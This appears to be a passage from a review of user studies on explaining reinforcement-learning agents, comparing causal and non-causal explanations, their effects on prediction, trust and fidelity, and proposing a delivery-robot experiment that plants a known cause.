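Nashed and colleagues measured preference alone. They showed 189 people in the United States and Canada three clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each clip, participants ranked seven explanations of what the car had done, all in the form "The car did this because...". Four came from the causal method and three from older, non-causal methods. This was the overall order:

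| Place | Method | What the explanation cites |
|---|---|---|
| Joint 1st | Causal | State features |
| Joint 1st | Causal | Future states and their values |
| 3rd | Non-causal | State features |
| Joint 4th | Causal | Rewards |
| Joint 4th | Causal | Transition probabilities |
| 6th | Non-causal | Rewards |
| 7th | Non-causal | Transition probabilities |

When two explanations cited the same kind of thing, people preferred the causal one. But they preferred the non-causal explanation citing state features to the causal ones citing rewards or transition probabilities, so the kind of content mattered as well as the method. It may be better to tell passengers that the lane next to them is empty than to give them a cause derived rigorously from the car's reward function.

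Even comparisons between explanations with the same kind of content do not show that people valued causality itself. In one example, the non-causal explanation was that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in the left lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. People could prefer the second explanation because it was more complete, without knowing whether those facts had influenced the car.

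People's ratings of an explanation can overstate or understate how much they learn from it. In the StarCraft study, people rated causal explanations as more complete, more detailed and more satisfying than relevant-variable explanations. Ratings of whether the explanation helped them understand differed by only 0.4 points on a five-point scale, which was not significant (p = 0.316), yet people given causal explanations made significantly better predictions.

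Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, found a sharper contrast. Their 29 participants predicted the moves of agents in a simulated search and rescue mission, first without an explanation and then with one. A language model wrote some of the explanations from a decision tree fitted to the agent's behaviour, and others from examples of the agent's states and actions. The odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times higher with the explanations from the tree, but when participants compared the two kinds side by side, they had no significant preference. They preferred a human expert's explanations to those from the tree, although the expert's did not lead to significantly better predictions.

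### Trust in the agent

None of the explanations in the StarCraft study significantly affected trust, which participants rated by how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed. Madumal and colleagues suggest that their agent may not be a trustworthy player. If so, a good explanation should lower people's trust, and treating every rise in trust as a success would favor the wrong explanations. Similarly, Alabdulkarim and colleagues' explanations had the highest average rating on every scale except trust.

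*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) found that participants who were more satisfied with a robot's explanations also trusted the robot more, with a strong correlation under all three kinds of explanation. This doesn't show that explanations raise trust, because people who give generous ratings may give them to both the explanation and the robot. Showing that would require comparing groups that received different explanations, as the StarCraft study did. The experts in the CausalXRL study rated their trust in the causal graphs between 4.00 and 4.75 out of 5, but they rated no other explanation for comparison.

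People's behaviour can reveal more about their trust than a questionnaire. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave an agent feedback, saw examples of how its behaviour had changed, and could then delegate a task to it. Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between three ways of choosing the examples. Participants delegated most often when the examples showed a salient contrast. This was also the only group in which people who delegated had significantly better agents than people who did not, so their trust depended on how good the agent was. However, a different group, who saw the exact situation they had given feedback on, felt they had best seen the effect of that feedback.

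### Convincing explanations and true ones

Zhang, Guo and colleagues wrote their agents' strategies by hand, so they knew the true reason for each move. Some agents cleared rubble and rescued victims as soon as they could, while others explored every room first. In situations where both strategies led to the same move, GPT-4 did not correctly identify an exploring agent's strategy in any of 20 cases when given only examples of the agent's behaviour. It described the agent as trying to rescue people, the expected goal on a rescue mission. When given the decision tree, it identified the strategy in 90% of cases but the agent's specific goal in only 35%.

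The false explanation was probably the more natural one to believe. Participants also marked the statements they thought were false, but their marks were not significantly related to which statements were actually false. Zhang, Guo and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect such errors, but the data are too imprecise to support that conclusion. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 0.3 to 10, so participants may have been fairly good at spotting errors or worse than chance.

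In follow-up interviews, some participants recognised that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the alternative, because it could have been true of an agent with a different policy.

A true explanation can also fail to help. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied agents that follow explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The explanations come from the same tree of goals and plans that determines the agent's choices, so they should give its real reasons. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague named Ann is not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If the question is why the agent did not take a colleague's card, it is enough to say that its own card was available and that it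 prefers to use its own.

Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers, and that these led to more trust and a stronger feeling of understanding. But explaining had no clear benefit over not explaining, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. One possible reason, illustrated by the six-part answer, is that true but irrelevant facts can make the relevant ones harder to notice.

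Some researchers have checked fidelity by computer instead of asking people. Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined the estimates of their extra networks and correctly identified the agent's actual action 72% of the time, or 76% with a trained classifier. This is useful evidence that the networks track the agent's behaviour, but they are not part of the policy, so changing them would not change what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues state that CausalXRL's graphs stand in for the agent's behaviour and are not meant to recover its internal reasoning, so their experts' eight correct answers are not evidence about that reasoning.

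Zhang, Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, much as people predict a pet's behavior by attributing thoughts to it. This seems right for someone who shares a corridor with the delivery robot and wants to know where it will go, but an engineer who has to repair the robot needs a more faithful explanation, because a repair based on the wrong cause will not work.

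### Planting a known cause

To test fidelity, researchers need to know the right answer in advance. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. They trained agents to make coffee in a fictional world where the ingredients might include lava, so that participants could not rely on common sense. The world never changed during training, so the agents performed badly when anything in it changed. The researchers then altered one object and asked 70 people what had gone wrong.

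All participants saw a video and four snapshots of the agent's attempt. One group also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated image of what the world should have looked like for the agent to act correctly. Participants picked one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What the experimenters did | Correct with images (%) | Correct without (%) |
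|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27 | 3 |
| Moved an essential object | 86 | 33 |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62 | 27 |
| Removed an essential object | 84 | 42 |
| All four | 65 | 27 |

The images helped a great deal, and participants took no longer to answer. But the training world was always the same, so an image of what the agent expected was close to a picture of that world before the tampering. Participants could have found the cause by spotting the difference between two pictures. A third group, given ordinary photographs of the original world, would have shown whether the generated images revealed anything about the agent that the photographs did not.

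The first row matters most for fidelity, because there the agent depended on something that the task did not require. Explanations are most necessary in such cases, and even with the images, nearly three quarters of the participants gave the wrong answer. The images also raised trust, although every participant had just watched the agent fail or waste effort in all four scenarios. (One item on the questionnaire was "I am wary of the tool", so some people may have been rating the error reports.)

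Gyevnar and Towers describe a method in which researchers train several agents on different rewards, including strange ones such as dying as soon as possible, and ask people to work out from the explanations which goal each agent has. The researchers must first check by experiment which goal each agent actually pursues, because training on a reward does not guarantee that an agent pursues it, as the CoinRun agent showed.

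The same idea would work for the delivery robot:

1. Train one robot to recharge when its battery is low and another to recharge every evening.
2. Change the battery reading and the clock separately, to confirm that each robot responds to the intended cause and ignores the other.
3. Generate explanations for both robots with the method under test, and check whether they name the right cause.
4. Show the explanations to participants and ask them to predict trips on which the two rules disagree.
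5. Give some participants the explanation that belongs to the other robot.

The third step tests the explanation's fidelity, and the fourth tests whether people can use it. The choice of trips matters because the two rules usually agree on ordinary trips. Only a charged battery in the evening or a low one by day will show that someone has the wrong rule in mind. The last step tests the ratings. If participants find the swapped explanation just as satisfying and trust the robot just as much, neither rating depends on whether the explanation is true.
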